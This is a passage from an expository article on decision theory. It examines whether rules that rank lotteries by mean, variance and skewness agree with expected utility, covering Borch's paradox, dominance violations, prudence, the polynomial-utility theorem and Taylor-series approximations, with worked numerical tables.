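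Within some families of distributions, variance is enough to rank lotteries with equal means. If two normal distributions have the same mean, the one with the lower variance dominates in the second order. Braouezec and Cagnol (2021), in *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance*, prove the same for beta distributions, which lie on a fixed interval and can be strongly skewed. If two beta distributions have the same mean, every risk-averse person therefore chooses the one with the lower variance, regardless of skewness.

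### Borch's paradox

In 1969 Karl Borch used first-order dominance to argue that mean-variance preferences are incoherent. Johnstone and Lindley set out the argument, which has three premises.

1. A person judges lotteries by mean and variance alone, and finds two different combinations equally good. Suppose that these are a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 15, and a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 25. The value function μ − σ, for example, gives both a value of −5.
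2. We can construct two-outcome lotteries with exactly these moments that share the same worse outcome and the same probabilities. Here ticket A pays 25 or −5 at even odds, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 at even odds.
3. Nobody who prefers more money can be indifferent between the two tickets, since B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more.

The construction is general. Take any two combinations (μ₁, σ₁) and (μ₂, σ₂) in which the higher mean comes with the higher standard deviation. The better outcome of lottery i is

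yᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ(σ₁ − σ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂),

with probability p = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²], and both lotteries otherwise pay x = (σ₁μ₂ − σ₂μ₁)/(σ₁ − σ₂). Borch concluded that no indifference curve between mean and standard deviation can exist, because every pair of points on such a curve leads to a contradiction.

Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. Many other pairs of lotteries have the same moments as the two tickets, and a reasonable person could be indifferent between the lotteries in some of those pairs. The argument shows only that the person cannot be indifferent in every such pair. But a mean-variance rule that applies to every lottery requires indifference in all of them.

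Baron replied in 1977 that the contradiction comes from quadratic utility. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about mean and variance, whatever the lottery, must have a quadratic utility function. If the function is concave, it rises to a peak and then falls, so beyond the peak the person would rather have less money. The two tickets differ only in whether they pay 25 or 45, so indifference requires u(25) = u(45), which puts the peak halfway between, at 35. The function u(x) = 70x − x², for example, gives 1,125 for both amounts. If no lottery on offer can pay more than 35, ticket B is unavailable and the contradiction disappears. Johnstone and Lindley add that a limit on the mean is not enough, because ticket B has a mean of only 20 but can pay 45, which is above the peak.

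Baron's reply defends mean-variance analysis as a form of expected utility when payoffs are limited. This defence does not cover someone who ranks lotteries by μ − σ, because μ − σ is not the expected value of any utility function. Limiting the payoffs does not change this. If the tickets pay in pence instead of pounds, the person is still indifferent between a ticket that pays 25p or −5p and one that pays 45p or −5p.

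We can also take the dominance argument further than Borch did. Suppose one lottery pays about £100,000 with a one-in-a-million chance and £10.90 otherwise, which gives a mean of £11 and a standard deviation of £100. Another pays £10.15 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise loses about £1,490, which gives a mean of £10 and a standard deviation of £15. The worst outcome of the first is better than the best outcome of the second. Someone who judges only by mean and variance, and respects dominance, must therefore prefer *every* lottery with the first mean and standard deviation to *every* lottery with the second. The same construction works for any two different means and any standard deviations. So a mean-variance rule that respects dominance for all lotteries must rank them by their means, and can use the variance only to break ties.

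Adding skewness seems to avoid the problem for these last two lotteries. Their skewness is very large and of opposite signs, so a three-moment rule can treat them differently from other lotteries with the same means and variances. The problem is harder to avoid with Borch's original tickets, because both are symmetric and therefore have zero skewness.

### Dominance violations by three-moment rules

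The linear standardised form, V = μ − aσ + bS, has Borch's problem at any odds. An example with a = 0.5 is the choice between a 10% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £20, each paying nothing otherwise.

| | 10% chance of £10 | 10% chance of £20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 6 |
| Standardised skewness | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| V | −0.5 + 2.67b | −1 + 2.67b |

A person who follows this rule picks the smaller prize at the same odds, whatever the value of b, because a stronger taste for skewness raises the value of both lotteries equally.

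The general condition is easy to derive. Suppose a lottery pays c + t with probability p and c otherwise, where t is positive. Then

μ = c + pt,  σ = t√(p(1 − p)),  S = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)),

V = c + t[p − a√(p(1 − p))] + bS.

The standardised skewness depends only on the probability, so t affects V only through the mean and the standard deviation. A larger prize lowers V if the square bracket is negative, or p < a√(p(1 − p)). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p < a²(1 − p), and therefore

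p < a²/(1 + a²).

The threshold is about 6% for a = 0.25, 20% for a = 0.5, and 50% for a = 1, the same as the odds of Borch's tickets. Any positive a produces some violations, and neither the size of the stakes nor the weight on skewness makes a difference.

The skewness term causes a separate violation when the chance of winning rises. At a 50% chance, one more percentage point adds 0.01t to the mean, barely changes the standard deviation and lowers S by 0.04, so the value of the lottery falls if t is less than 4b. In the rule fitted to the logarithmic buyer's valuations of the two houses, b is £1,245, so this happens for prizes up to almost £5,000. That rule values a 50% chance of £4,000 at about £1,622 and a 51% chance at about £1,612, so a buyer who followed it would choose the smaller chance of the same prize.

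The other forms of the rule also violate first-order dominance, in different places. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 again:

- In the variance form, take a lottery that pays £0, £5 or £10 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Raising the middle payoff to £6 lowers V from −1.25 to −2.75. The increase raises the mean, but it also leaves the £0 outcome further below the mean and the £10 outcome closer to it, so the third central moment falls from zero to −18.75.
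- In the cube-root form, a 10% chance of £1 million has a value of about −£8,400, and a one-in-100,000 chance has a value of about £580.
- In the form with bσS as its skewness term, a 10% chance of £1 million is worth only £30,000, less than a third of the value of a one-in-a-million chance.

In the cube-root form, but not in the linear standardised form, a larger b can reverse the choice between a 10% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £20. With a = 0.5, b above about 0.12 is enough. However, a larger b also increases the tendency to overvalue long shots.

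Expected utility with an increasing u never leads to a choice of this kind, so if a person knowingly took the smaller prize at the same odds, that would be strong evidence against it. The violations also count against the three-moment rules as descriptions of people who would not make such a choice. A supporter can restrict a rule to lotteries where it does not violate dominance, but for the linear standardised form, limiting payoffs does not prevent the first violation. The restriction must also exclude low probabilities of winning, where positive skewness is greatest.

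### Downside risk and prudence

We can also use dominance to define a preference for skewness without adding a skewness term to a value function. In 1980 Menezes, Geiss and Tressler defined an increase in downside risk as a change that shifts variation from the right of a distribution to the left but leaves the mean and variance unchanged. One lottery has less downside risk than another if they have the same mean and variance and the first dominates the second in the third order. House B, for example, has less downside risk than house A. Menezes, Geiss and Tressler showed that expected-utility maximisers dislike every increase in downside risk exactly when they are prudent.

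In 2006 Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger gave a definition of prudence that does not assume expected utility. A person with wealth w faces two equally likely situations, and must place two unwelcome items in them: a certain loss k and a risk ε that averages zero. A prudent person always prefers to put one item in each situation (option B) rather than both in the same one (option A). Under expected utility, this means that

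u(w − k) − E[u(w − k + ε)] > u(w) − E[u(w + ε)].

The left side is the utility a poorer person loses by bearing the risk, and the right side is the same loss for a richer person. A prudent person therefore finds the same risk less harmful when they have more money. For a small risk the loss is about −½u″ times the variance of ε, and it falls as wealth rises exactly when u‴ is positive. Arditti derived the same condition from falling risk aversion.

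Ebert (2013), in *Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences*, worked out what such choices imply for every moment. A 2010 working paper by Ebert under the same title gives examples with w = 2 and k = 1:

| Risk ε | Option B (prudent) | Option A | Third central moment, B and A | Fourth central moment, B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 (1/2 each) | 1 (3/4), 3 (1/4) | 0 (1/4), 2 (3/4) | 0.75 and −0.75 | 1.31 and 1.31 |
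| +3 (1/4), −1 (3/4) | 1 (7/8), 5 (1/8) | 0 (3/8), 2 (1/2), 4 (1/8) | 5.25 and 0.75 | 18.81 and 6.81 |
| −3 (1/4), +1 (3/4) | −1 (1/8), 1 (1/2), 3 (3/8) | −2 (1/8), 2 (7/8) | −0.75 and −5.25 | 6.81 and 18.81 |

Options A and B always have the same mean and variance, and B has the higher third central moment by 1.5k times the variance of ε. Ebert proved that B also has the higher fifth, seventh and every later odd central moment. For an odd number n, the difference is the sum, over even j from 2 to n − 1, of

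C(n, j) × E[εʲ] × (k/2)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Every term is positive because even powers are never negative. The fourth central moments differ by 2kE[ε³], which can have either sign. In the second row, the prudent option has almost three times the fourth central moment of the alternative.

This is why prudence requires more than liking a larger third moment. A prudent person must choose B whether its fourth moment is higher or lower than A's. But suppose a person likes the third central moment and strongly dislikes the fourth, as investors supposedly do. If avoiding one unit of the fourth matters more to them than gaining 0.375 units of the third, they will choose option A in the second row and so fail to be prudent.

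A prudent person does not always prefer the larger third moment, either. The logarithmic buyer is prudent but preferred an even chance of £3 or £9 to a more positively skewed lottery with the same mean and variance. Less downside risk implies a higher third central moment, but the converse is false. Xu and *PySDTest* (2023), the guide to a software package for dominance tests, describe third-order dominance as a preference for positive skewness. That description is accurate only if "skewness" means more than the third moment.

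Baumann (2023), in *How Useful is Statistical Skewness of Financial Data in Decision Making?*, notes that the third moment does not always match the usual idea of skewness. In one of Ebert's examples, the first lottery pays 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 5/16, 10/16 and 1/16, and the second pays −1, 1 or 3 with probabilities 1/16, 10/16 and 5/16. They are mirror images around a mean of 1.5, and the first has the longer right tail. Their variances are equal and their third central moments are both zero. The first central moment that differs is the fifth, which is 3.75 for the first lottery and −3.75 for the second. Anyone who ranks lotteries only by their first three moments must therefore be indifferent between them, but a buyer with logarithmic utility who already has £2 values the first about 2p more.

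In expected utility, the preference for the first lottery depends on the fifth derivative of u and does not follow from prudence. Ebert showed that every odd order of risk preference from the third upwards implies its own kind of preference for skewness. The commonly used utility functions imply all of these preferences, so a person with such a function responds to features of a lottery's shape that no three-moment rule can account for.

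For some lotteries the third moment is a sufficient guide. Ebert proved that the odd central moments of a two-outcome lottery, from the third upwards, all have the same sign, which depends only on whether the better outcome is the less likely one. Ebert also cites a 2010 theorem by Chiu that gives a condition for comparing two lotteries by mean, variance and skewness alone, which all pairs of two-outcome lotteries satisfy. When the condition holds and the means and variances are equal, every prudent expected-utility maximiser prefers the more positively skewed lottery.

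## When a moment rule is exactly expected utility

Expected utility and a preference for skewness lead to the same choice for many pairs of lotteries, but agreement on every pair is a much stricter requirement. The independence axiom makes expected utility linear in the probabilities, so a moment rule can match it on every pair only if it ranks lotteries in the same order as some function that is linear in the probabilities.

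### Which moments are linear in the probabilities

The raw moments of a lottery are the averages of its payoffs (E[X]), their squares (E[X²]), their cubes (E[X³]) and so on. Each is a sum of fixed numbers weighted by their probabilities, so it is an expected utility, with u(x) equal to x, x², x³ and so on. If a mixture leads to lottery L with probability α and to lottery M otherwise, its E[X²] is α times that of L plus (1 − α) times that of M, and the same holds for the other raw moments.

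Variance and the third central moment measure distances from the mean, and the mean changes when the probabilities do. Let D be the mean of L minus the mean of M. For the mixture,

σ² = ασ²(L) + (1 − α)σ²(M) + α(1 − α)D²,

m₃ = αm₃(L) + (1 − α)m₃(M) + 3α(1 − α)D[σ²(L) − σ²(M)] + α(1 − α)(1 − 2α)D³.

The extra terms disappear if L and M have equal means, but not in general. The standard deviation and the standardised skewness are further from linear, because they involve a square root and a ratio.

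However, a non-linear formula can rank lotteries in the same order as a linear one, just as squaring positive numbers preserves their order. We therefore need a test that depends only on the ranking.

### The polynomial-utility theorem

Consider two lotteries over a person's total wealth. One pays £20 or £40 at even odds. The other pays £10 with probability 1/8, £30 with probability 3/4 and £50 with probability 1/8. Both have a mean of 30, a variance of 100 and a third central moment of zero, so anyone who follows a three-moment rule, in whatever form, must be indifferent between them. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent only if

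½u(20) + ½u(40) = ⅛u(10) + ¾u(30) + ⅛u(50).

Multiplying by 8 and moving everything to one side gives

u(10) − 4u(20) + 6u(30) − 4u(40) + u(50) = 0.

The same construction works from any starting amount x with any step h. If a three-moment rule and expected utility agree on all lotteries, then for every x and h

u(x) − 4u(x + h) + 6u(x + 2h) − 4u(x + 3h) + u(x + 4h) = 0.

For small h, the left side is approximately h⁴ times the fourth derivative of u. That derivative must therefore be zero everywhere, so u is a polynomial of degree at most three. This proof assumes that u is smooth, but the result also holds if u is only continuous. Conversely, the expected value of any such polynomial depends only on the first three moments.

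Muller and Machina show in *Moment preferences and polynomial utility* (1987) that, for any n, if an expected-utility maximiser's ranking of all lotteries depends only on the first n moments, u is a polynomial of degree n or less. With two moments, u must be quadratic, and Baron used this case in reply to Borch. The earlier proof for two moments relied on an assumption about mixtures of lotteries. Johnstone and Lindley proved a stronger version without that assumption in *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility* (2011).

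The utility functions that economists use most, such as logarithms, powers with fractional exponents and exponentials, are not polynomials. The logarithmic buyer values the even chance of £20 or £40 at £28.28 and the three-outcome lottery at £27.87, because the latter has four times the fourth central moment. The disagreement can be much larger. *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* shows that a risk-averse investor with any common utility function may prefer a project that has a lower mean, a higher variance and a lower positive skewness than the alternative. These two lotteries over total wealth illustrate this for the logarithm:

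| | £3 (55%) or £10 (45%) | £0.10 (10%), £6 (80%) or £14 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.15 | 6.21 |
| Variance | 12.13 | 9.84 |
| Third central moment | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Standardised skewness | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Certainty equivalent | £5.16 | £4.34 |

The lottery on the right is better on every moment in the table, but it has a 10% chance of near ruin. No three-moment rule whose score rises with mean and skewness and falls with variance can reproduce the logarithmic buyer's choice.

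### Cubic utility

The remaining candidate is u(x) = c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³, where a constant would make no difference. Since E[X²] = μ² + σ² and E[X³] = μ³ + 3μσ² + σ³S,

EU = c₁μ + c₂(μ² + σ²) + c₃(μ³ + 3μσ² + σ³S)

= u(μ) + (c₂ + 3c₃μ)σ² + c₃σ³S.

This three-moment rule matches expected utility exactly for every lottery. Unlike in rules with fixed weights, the penalty for variance depends on the mean, and the reward for a unit of standardised skewness grows with the cube of the standard deviation.

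A person with this utility function likes skewness if c₃ is positive, which makes the third derivative, 6c₃, positive too. The second derivative, 2c₂ + 6c₃x, is then a rising straight line that must cross zero, at x = −c₂/(3c₃). Above that amount the function is convex, so the person seeks risk.

The utility function u(x) = 400x − 30x² + x³, with x in thousands of pounds, always has a positive slope, so unlike a quadratic it never implies that less money is better. Its second derivative, 6x − 60, is negative below £10,000 and positive above it. Below £10,000, a person with this utility function is strongly risk averse and values an even chance of nothing or £10,000 at about £3,180. Above £10,000, the same person is risk seeking and values an even chance of £10,000 or £30,000 at about £25,160, well over its mean of £20,000.

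The cubic also fits badly with Arditti's reason for expecting a taste for skewness, that people become less risk averse as they get richer. Its risk aversion falls as wealth rises only between about £4,200 and £10,000. Below £4,200, risk aversion increases with wealth, even though the third derivative is positive throughout.

The value functions with fixed weights from the section on portfolio choice can now be ruled out as expected utility. Under these functions, adding the same sum to every payoff raises the value of every lottery by that sum, so choices never depend on how much money the person already has. Expected utility then requires −u″/u′ to be a constant k, so that u″ = −ku′. But u is a polynomial, and the second derivative of a polynomial has a lower degree than the first, so k must be 0. Then u is a straight line and only the mean matters. The linear standardised form is therefore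 not expected utility unless a and b are both zero, and the variance and cube-root forms are not expected utility either.

### A common-ratio example

Four simple lotteries show the conflict for the linear standardised form. With a = 0.2 and b = £0.10, V = μ − 0.2σ + 0.1S.

| Lottery | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised skewness | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3 for certain | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
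| 80% chance of £4 | 3.20 | 1.60 | −1.50 | 2.73 |
| 25% chance of £3 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.606 |
| 20% chance of £4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.630 |

A person who follows the rule takes £3 for certain over an 80% chance of £4, but takes a 20% chance of £4 over a 25% chance of £3. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring the certain £3 means that

u(3) > 0.8u(4) + 0.2u(0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 and adding 0.75u(0) gives

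0.25u(3) + 0.75u(0) > 0.2u(4) + 0.8u(0).

An expected-utility maximiser who prefers a certain £3 to an 80% chance of £4 must therefore also prefer a 25% chance of £3 to a 20% chance of £4. The independence axiom gives the same result without a formula, because a 25% chance of £3 is a one-in-four chance of getting the certain £3, and a 20% chance of £4 is a one-in-four chance of playing the 80% lottery.

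Skewness causes the reversal. An 80% chance of £4 is negatively skewed, and a 20% chance of £4 is positively skewed to the same degree. Without the skewness term, the rule gives the 25% chance of £3 a value of 0.490 and the 20% chance of £4 a value of 0.480, so the reversal disappears. Neither choice involves a dominated lottery, so the example does not rely on the rule's violations of dominance.

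Many people make this pair of choices. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, describes the same problem with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000 and reports much evidence that people choose the certain $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000. Allais discovered this pattern, which economists call the common-ratio effect because the ratio of the two chances of winning is the same in both choices.

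The effect counts against expected utility as a description of behaviour, but it only weakly supports the linear standardised form. With b fixed at 10 pence (or cents), the reversal occurs only if the larger prize is below about £13.55 (or $13.55). At $3,000 and $4,000, the rule favours the 25% chance of $3,000 over the 20% chance of $4,000. To produce the observed pattern at those stakes, b must be hundreds of times larger, which worsens the rule's absurdities at small stakes. Probability weighting accounts for the pattern at both scales. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and money at face value, an 80% chance of £4 is worth £2.43, a 25% chance of £3 is worth £0.87 and a 20% chance of £4 is worth £1.04. All three values rise in proportion to the prizes.

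### Indifference between mixtures

Johnstone and Lindley also argue against mean-variance rules from a premise they call Buridan's axiom. Under this axiom, someone who finds two lotteries equally good must find every probability mixture of them equally good as well. The axiom follows from independence.

Suppose a person ranks lotteries by μ − 0.5σ. A certain £10 and a lottery with a mean of £20 and a standard deviation of £20 both have a value of 10. A fair coin toss between them has a mean of £15 and a variance of 0.5 × 400 + 0.25 × 100 = 225, so its standard deviation is £15 and its value is 7.5. The person is therefore indifferent between the two options but would pay up to £2.50 to have either one instead of the coin toss.

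To satisfy the axiom, the person must be equally happy with all the mixtures of the certain £10 and the lottery. The means and standard deviations of these mixtures lie on the circle

σ² + (μ − 35)² = 25².

Quadratic utility produces indifference curves of exactly this shape. But the circle stops at a standard deviation of £25, and Johnstone and Lindley also assume that a large enough mean can compensate for any standard deviation. Some lottery with a standard deviation of £30 must then be as good as the certain £10. Mixtures of that lottery with the certain £10 lie on a larger circle, which includes a mixture with a standard deviation of £20 and a mean below £18. The person would be indifferent between this mixture and the original lottery, which has the same standard deviation and a mean of £20, even though they prefer higher means. Johnstone and Lindley conclude that no mean-variance rule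 can satisfy these conditions for all lotteries, which is much the same conclusion as that of Borch's paradox but follows from a more general argument.

Adding skewness can change the direction of the difficulty but does not remove it. Under the rule in the common-ratio example, a 20% chance of £4 is as good as a certain 63p. A coin toss between the two is worth about 72p, so the person would pay about 9p to have the choice made by coin toss.

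John Chipman in 1973 and Baron in 1977 replied that investors choose portfolios rather than randomised mixtures. An investor with £10 can put half into each of two assets instead of tossing a coin to choose between them. In the example with the certain £10, the half-and-half portfolio has the same mean as the coin toss, £15, but a standard deviation of £10 instead of £15. Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers the portfolio because, whatever the two assets pay, the utility of the average payoff is at least as high as the average of the two utilities. If assets are divisible, such an investor can ignore mixtures.

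This is a reasonable defence of mean-variance analysis in asset markets, where nobody trades explicit mixtures of shares. But Johnstone and Lindley point out that a single share can itself be a mixture, since a firm's prospects may depend on the result of a lawsuit or a change in regulation. Some betting firms also sell a "mystery bet" on a random horse. The defence is weak for choices between lotteries, because an experimenter can offer people a mixture and give them no way to split their money.

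### Axioms for moment rules

A moment rule might still be a sensible way to choose even when it doesn't match expected utility. Johnstone and Lindley quote Markowitz's 1959 view that the validity of mean-variance analysis is not necessarily connected to that of expected utility. *Mean-Variance Utility* accordingly gives axioms for preferences that depend on mean and variance, including four types of preference in which the two enter as separate terms.

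A particularly simple set comes from Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. Let C(X) be a person's certainty equivalent for lottery X. The axioms are:

1. Certainty: a sure amount is worth its face value.
2. Aversion to spreads: if Y has the same mean as X but X dominates it in the second order, then C(Y) is no higher than C(X).
3. Additivity: if X and Y are independent, then C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

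On the set of all lotteries with finite moments, including those with unbounded payoffs, these axioms hold exactly when C(X) = μ − kσ² for some k ≥ 0.

The proof adds an independent background risk to both lotteries. If X and Y have the same mean and X has the lower variance, there is an independent risk Z such that X + Z dominates Y + Z in the second order, even if X does not dominate Y. By aversion to spreads, C(X + Z) is at least C(Y + Z). Additivity lets us subtract C(Z) from both sides, so C(X) is at least C(Y).

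Suppose X and Y have the same mean and variance, but C(X) is higher than C(Y) by ε. Take n independent copies of each, and add one more small risk to the copies of X. The X group now has the larger total variance, so its total value cannot be higher. But its total value exceeds that of the Y group by nε plus a fixed amount, and this sum is positive when n is large enough. This contradiction means ε must be zero, so C can depend only on the mean and variance. Additivity then makes the penalty proportional to the variance.

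Skewness disappears from the rule because of the second axiom. The third axiom would allow it, since the third central moment is also additive. De la Cerda (2026), in *A Characterization of the Cumulants as Continuous Moment-Based Statistics*, proves that any additive and continuous function of finitely many moments is a weighted sum of cumulants. These are additive statistics, and the first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment. With three moments and the certainty axiom, the rule must therefore take the variance form, μ − aσ² + bm₃, where a and b can each have either sign. *The geometry of higher order modern portfolio theory* (2025) builds a portfolio objective from cumulants because they are additive.

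The linear standardised form has no such justification, because neither the standard deviation nor the standardised skewness is additive. With a = 0.2 and b = £0.10, one 20% chance of £4 is worth 63p, but a hundred independent ones are worth £76.82 together, rather than the £63 you get by adding their separate values.

The variance form fails the second axiom if b is not zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, it values a fair bet with a 99% chance of losing £1 and a 1% chance of winning £99 at £920.70. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that the same three axioms still rule out skewness on the set of all lotteries with finite variance, leaving only the mean and variance. If the set also includes lotteries with infinite variance but a finite mean, only the mean remains.

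Additivity is open to dispute. A person's existing wealth is a sure amount, so it is independent of any lottery. The axiom therefore implies that rich and poor people with the same k place the same value on any given lottery. Arditti's case for skewness began by denying this, so the axiom that favours the third central moment conflicts with one of the main reasons for caring about that moment.

Pomatto and colleagues show that if we require additive rules to respect first-order dominance, instead of requiring aversion to spreads, the only rule left is the mean. The reason is again background risk, which need not be enormous. An even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 does not dominate receiving nothing, but it does once the person also bears a certain independent risk with a standard deviation of $3,525.

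Such background risks need heavy tails, so more rules are possible if all payoffs have limits. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, prove that the additive rules that respect first-order dominance on bounded lotteries are the weighted averages of certainty equivalents under constant absolute risk aversion, with the best and worst possible payoffs as limiting cases. For a level of risk aversion r, this certainty equivalent is

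−(1/r) ln E[e^(−rX)] = μ − (r/2)σ² + (r²/6)m₃ − …

when the series converges. The weight on the third central moment is positive whether the person avoids risk or seeks it. With a single r, the rule is expected utility with an exponential utility function. An average over several values of r still responds positively to the third central moment but violates the independence axiom. Neither is a three-moment rule, because the series continues through all the higher cumulants.

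## Moments as an approximation to expected utility

No three-moment rule agrees with expected utility on every pair of lotteries when utility is logarithmic or takes any other commonly used form. Much of the finance literature uses a weaker standard, under which a rule need only come close to expected utility on the risks investors actually take. The usual argument for such a rule uses a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers of the distance from a chosen point.

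### The expansion around mean wealth

Let x be the person's final wealth, μ its mean and d = x − μ the deviation. Expanding u around μ gives

u(x) = u(μ) + u′(μ)d + ½u″(μ)d² + ⅙u‴(μ)d³ + …

To get expected utility, average both sides over the outcomes. The average of d is zero, so the second term disappears. The average of d² is the variance and the average of d³ is the third central moment. Stopping there leaves

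EU ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ² + ⅙u‴(μ)m₃.

The approximation is exact for a cubic utility function. For other utility functions, the first omitted term is the fourth derivative times the fourth central moment, divided by 24.

Dividing by the slope u′(μ) turns the result into money. To the same order, the certainty equivalent is

c ≈ μ − ½Aσ² + ⅙APm₃,

where A = −u″(μ)/u′(μ) is risk aversion at mean wealth and P = −u‴(μ)/u″(μ) is a matching measure of prudence. For logarithmic utility, A is 1/μ and P is 2/μ, so c ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ) + m₃/(3μ²).

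Both weights depend on the mean. When mean wealth rises from £1,000 to £10,000, the logarithmic buyer's penalty for a unit of variance falls to a tenth and the reward for a unit of m₃ falls to a hundredth. A variance form with fixed a and b can therefore match this buyer at only one level of mean wealth. The linear standardised form fits worse, because it gives a unit of S the fixed weight b, whereas the weight in the approximation is σ³/(3μ²).

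### From derivatives to a taste for skewness

Arditti used this expansion to argue that a person with a positive u‴ likes skewness. In 1980, R. C. Scott and P. A. Horvath extended the argument to every moment. Jondeau and Rockinger report that Scott and Horvath assumed the person always wants more money, becomes less risk averse as wealth rises, and has the same attitude to each moment at every level of wealth. These assumptions imply that the odd derivatives of u are positive and the even ones negative.

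If the third derivative u‴ were negative everywhere, the slope of u would fall faster and faster and eventually become negative, so the person would want less money. So if u‴ has the same sign everywhere, it must be positive. Similarly, a positive fourth derivative would make u″ rise faster and faster until the person became risk seeking, so the fourth derivative must be negative. Many writers conclude that investors like the mean and skewness and dislike variance and kurtosis.

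The signs alone are not enough to establish that conclusion. Each sign gives the direction of one term's effect, but a choice depends on the sum of all the terms, including those the approximation leaves out.

### Small risks and real portfolios

Samuelson (1970), in *The Fundamental Approximation Theorem of Portfolio Analysis*, gave the theoretical case for leaving out the higher-order terms. If every deviation from the mean shrinks by a factor t, the variance shrinks by t², the third central moment by t³ and the fourth by t⁴. When all outcomes lie close to the mean, each term is therefore much smaller than the one before, and the first few are enough. An investor who revises a portfolio often faces a series of such small risks, because prices usually move less in a week than in a year.

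By the same reasoning, skewness is unimportant for small risks. Under logarithmic utility, the skewness term is ⅔ × S × σ/μ times the size of the variance term. If S is 1 and the standard deviation is 2% of wealth, the skewness term is about 1.3% of the variance term.

In 1979 Haim Levy and Markowitz tested the approximation on past returns, treating each fund's or share's record as a lottery. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, gives the correlations between expected utility and a function of the mean and variance alone:

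| Utility function | Returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 149 investment funds, annual | 0.997 |
| Logarithmic | 97 single shares, annual | 0.880 |
| Logarithmic | 97 single shares, monthly | 0.995 |
| Logarithmic | 19 portfolios of five or six shares, annual | 0.998 |
| Exponential, extreme risk aversion | 149 investment funds, annual | 0.447 |

The pattern fits Samuelson's argument, since shorter periods and a little diversification both bring the outcomes closer together. Levy and Markowitz dismissed the last case as pathological. An investor with that utility function would prefer a guaranteed 10% return to an even chance of no gain or a gain of a billion per cent.

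Later work mostly agrees. Levy and Markowitz had compared a finite list of distributions, and *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) extended the comparison to the infinitely many portfolios an investor can form. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* found that the portfolios with the highest expected logarithmic utility were often almost identical to mean-variance ones. Markowitz cites a 1994 study by Walter Hlawitschka in which the approximation did well even for portfolios of ten call options (rights to buy a share at a fixed price). He also cites a 1986 study by Robert Grauer in which it could do badly for investors who borrowed heavily. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), Markowitz argues that critics confuse sufficient conditions for using mean and variance with necessary ones. Either normal returns or quadratic utility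 is sufficient, but an investor can do well using mean and variance when neither condition holds.

These results are evidence only for the two-moment approximation. Jondeau and Rockinger suggest that it did so well because the returns came from elliptical distributions, a symmetric family that includes the normal. Within that family, the mean and variance determine expected utility exactly for any utility function. Such data contain almost no differences in skewness, so they cannot show how well a three-moment rule would handle such differences.

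Jondeau and Rockinger tested the approximation on less regular returns. For an investor with exponential utility and no risk-free asset, they compared the portfolio that maximizes expected utility with those chosen using two, three and four moments. When returns were slightly non-normal, all the methods gave almost the same portfolio. When returns were strongly non-normal, the mean-variance portfolio could be far from the best one, while three or four moments gave a good approximation. The loss from using four moments was very small in every case. When the investor could also hold a risk-free asset, the differences almost vanished.

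### A small lottery and a long shot

Lotteries can be much more skewed than portfolios. Suppose a buyer with logarithmic utility and £1,000 is offered two fair bets. The small lottery wins £90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses £10. The long shot wins £9,990 with probability 0.001 and otherwise also loses £10. The table gives the approximate and exact values of each bet to the buyer.

| Moments used | Small lottery | Long shot |
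|---|---|---|
| Two | −45.0p | −£48.72 |
| Three | −42.6p | +£326.29 |
| Four | −42.8p | −£890.04 |
| Exact value | −42.7p | −£7.61 |

Adding the third moment removes most of the error for the small lottery. For the long shot, it makes a risk-averse buyer, who would refuse every fair bet, appear willing to pay £326. Adding a fifth moment would raise this apparent value to about £48 billion.

The series for ln x around μ converges only if no outcome is more than twice the mean. Winning the long shot brings the buyer's wealth to £10,990, a deviation from the mean of 9.99μ. The ratio of each term to the one before it approaches −9.99, so the terms grow without limit. The buyer stakes just 1% of wealth, but the risk is not small in Samuelson's sense, which requires every outcome to be close to the mean.

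Jondeau and Rockinger note the same limit for power utility functions, while the series for exponential utility always converges. They consider the range of convergence wide enough for shares and bonds that an investor has not sold short, but perhaps too narrow for options. *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility* raises the same concern about securities that let investors create almost any distribution of returns.

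Adding terms does not reliably improve the approximation, even inside the range where the series converges. Jondeau and Rockinger cite examples by Hlawitschka in which the series converges but an extra term makes the approximation worse. Fahrenwaldt and Sun prove in *Expected utility approximation and portfolio optimisation* that, for power utility in a standard continuous-time market model, a higher-order polynomial is not necessarily more accurate.

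### Choices against the moments

Convergence does not guarantee that a few moments rank lotteries correctly. The earlier pair of lotteries (£20 or £40 at even odds, against £10, £30 or £50) have the same first three moments, and they still do if every payoff is lowered by £9.99. The second lottery then has a one-in-eight chance of paying only £0.01. No outcome exceeds twice the mean, so the series still converges, but the logarithmic buyer now values the first lottery at £17.33 and the second at £8.44. *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, by Brockett and Kahane (1992), proves that the certainty equivalents of lotteries with the same moments can differ by extremely large amounts.

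The logarithmic buyer has already preferred one lottery that was worse on all three moments, but there the alternative carried a 10% chance of near ruin. This pair is milder:

| | £19.80 (50.5%) or £40 (49.5%) | £10 (12.5%), £30 (75%) or £50.20 (12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
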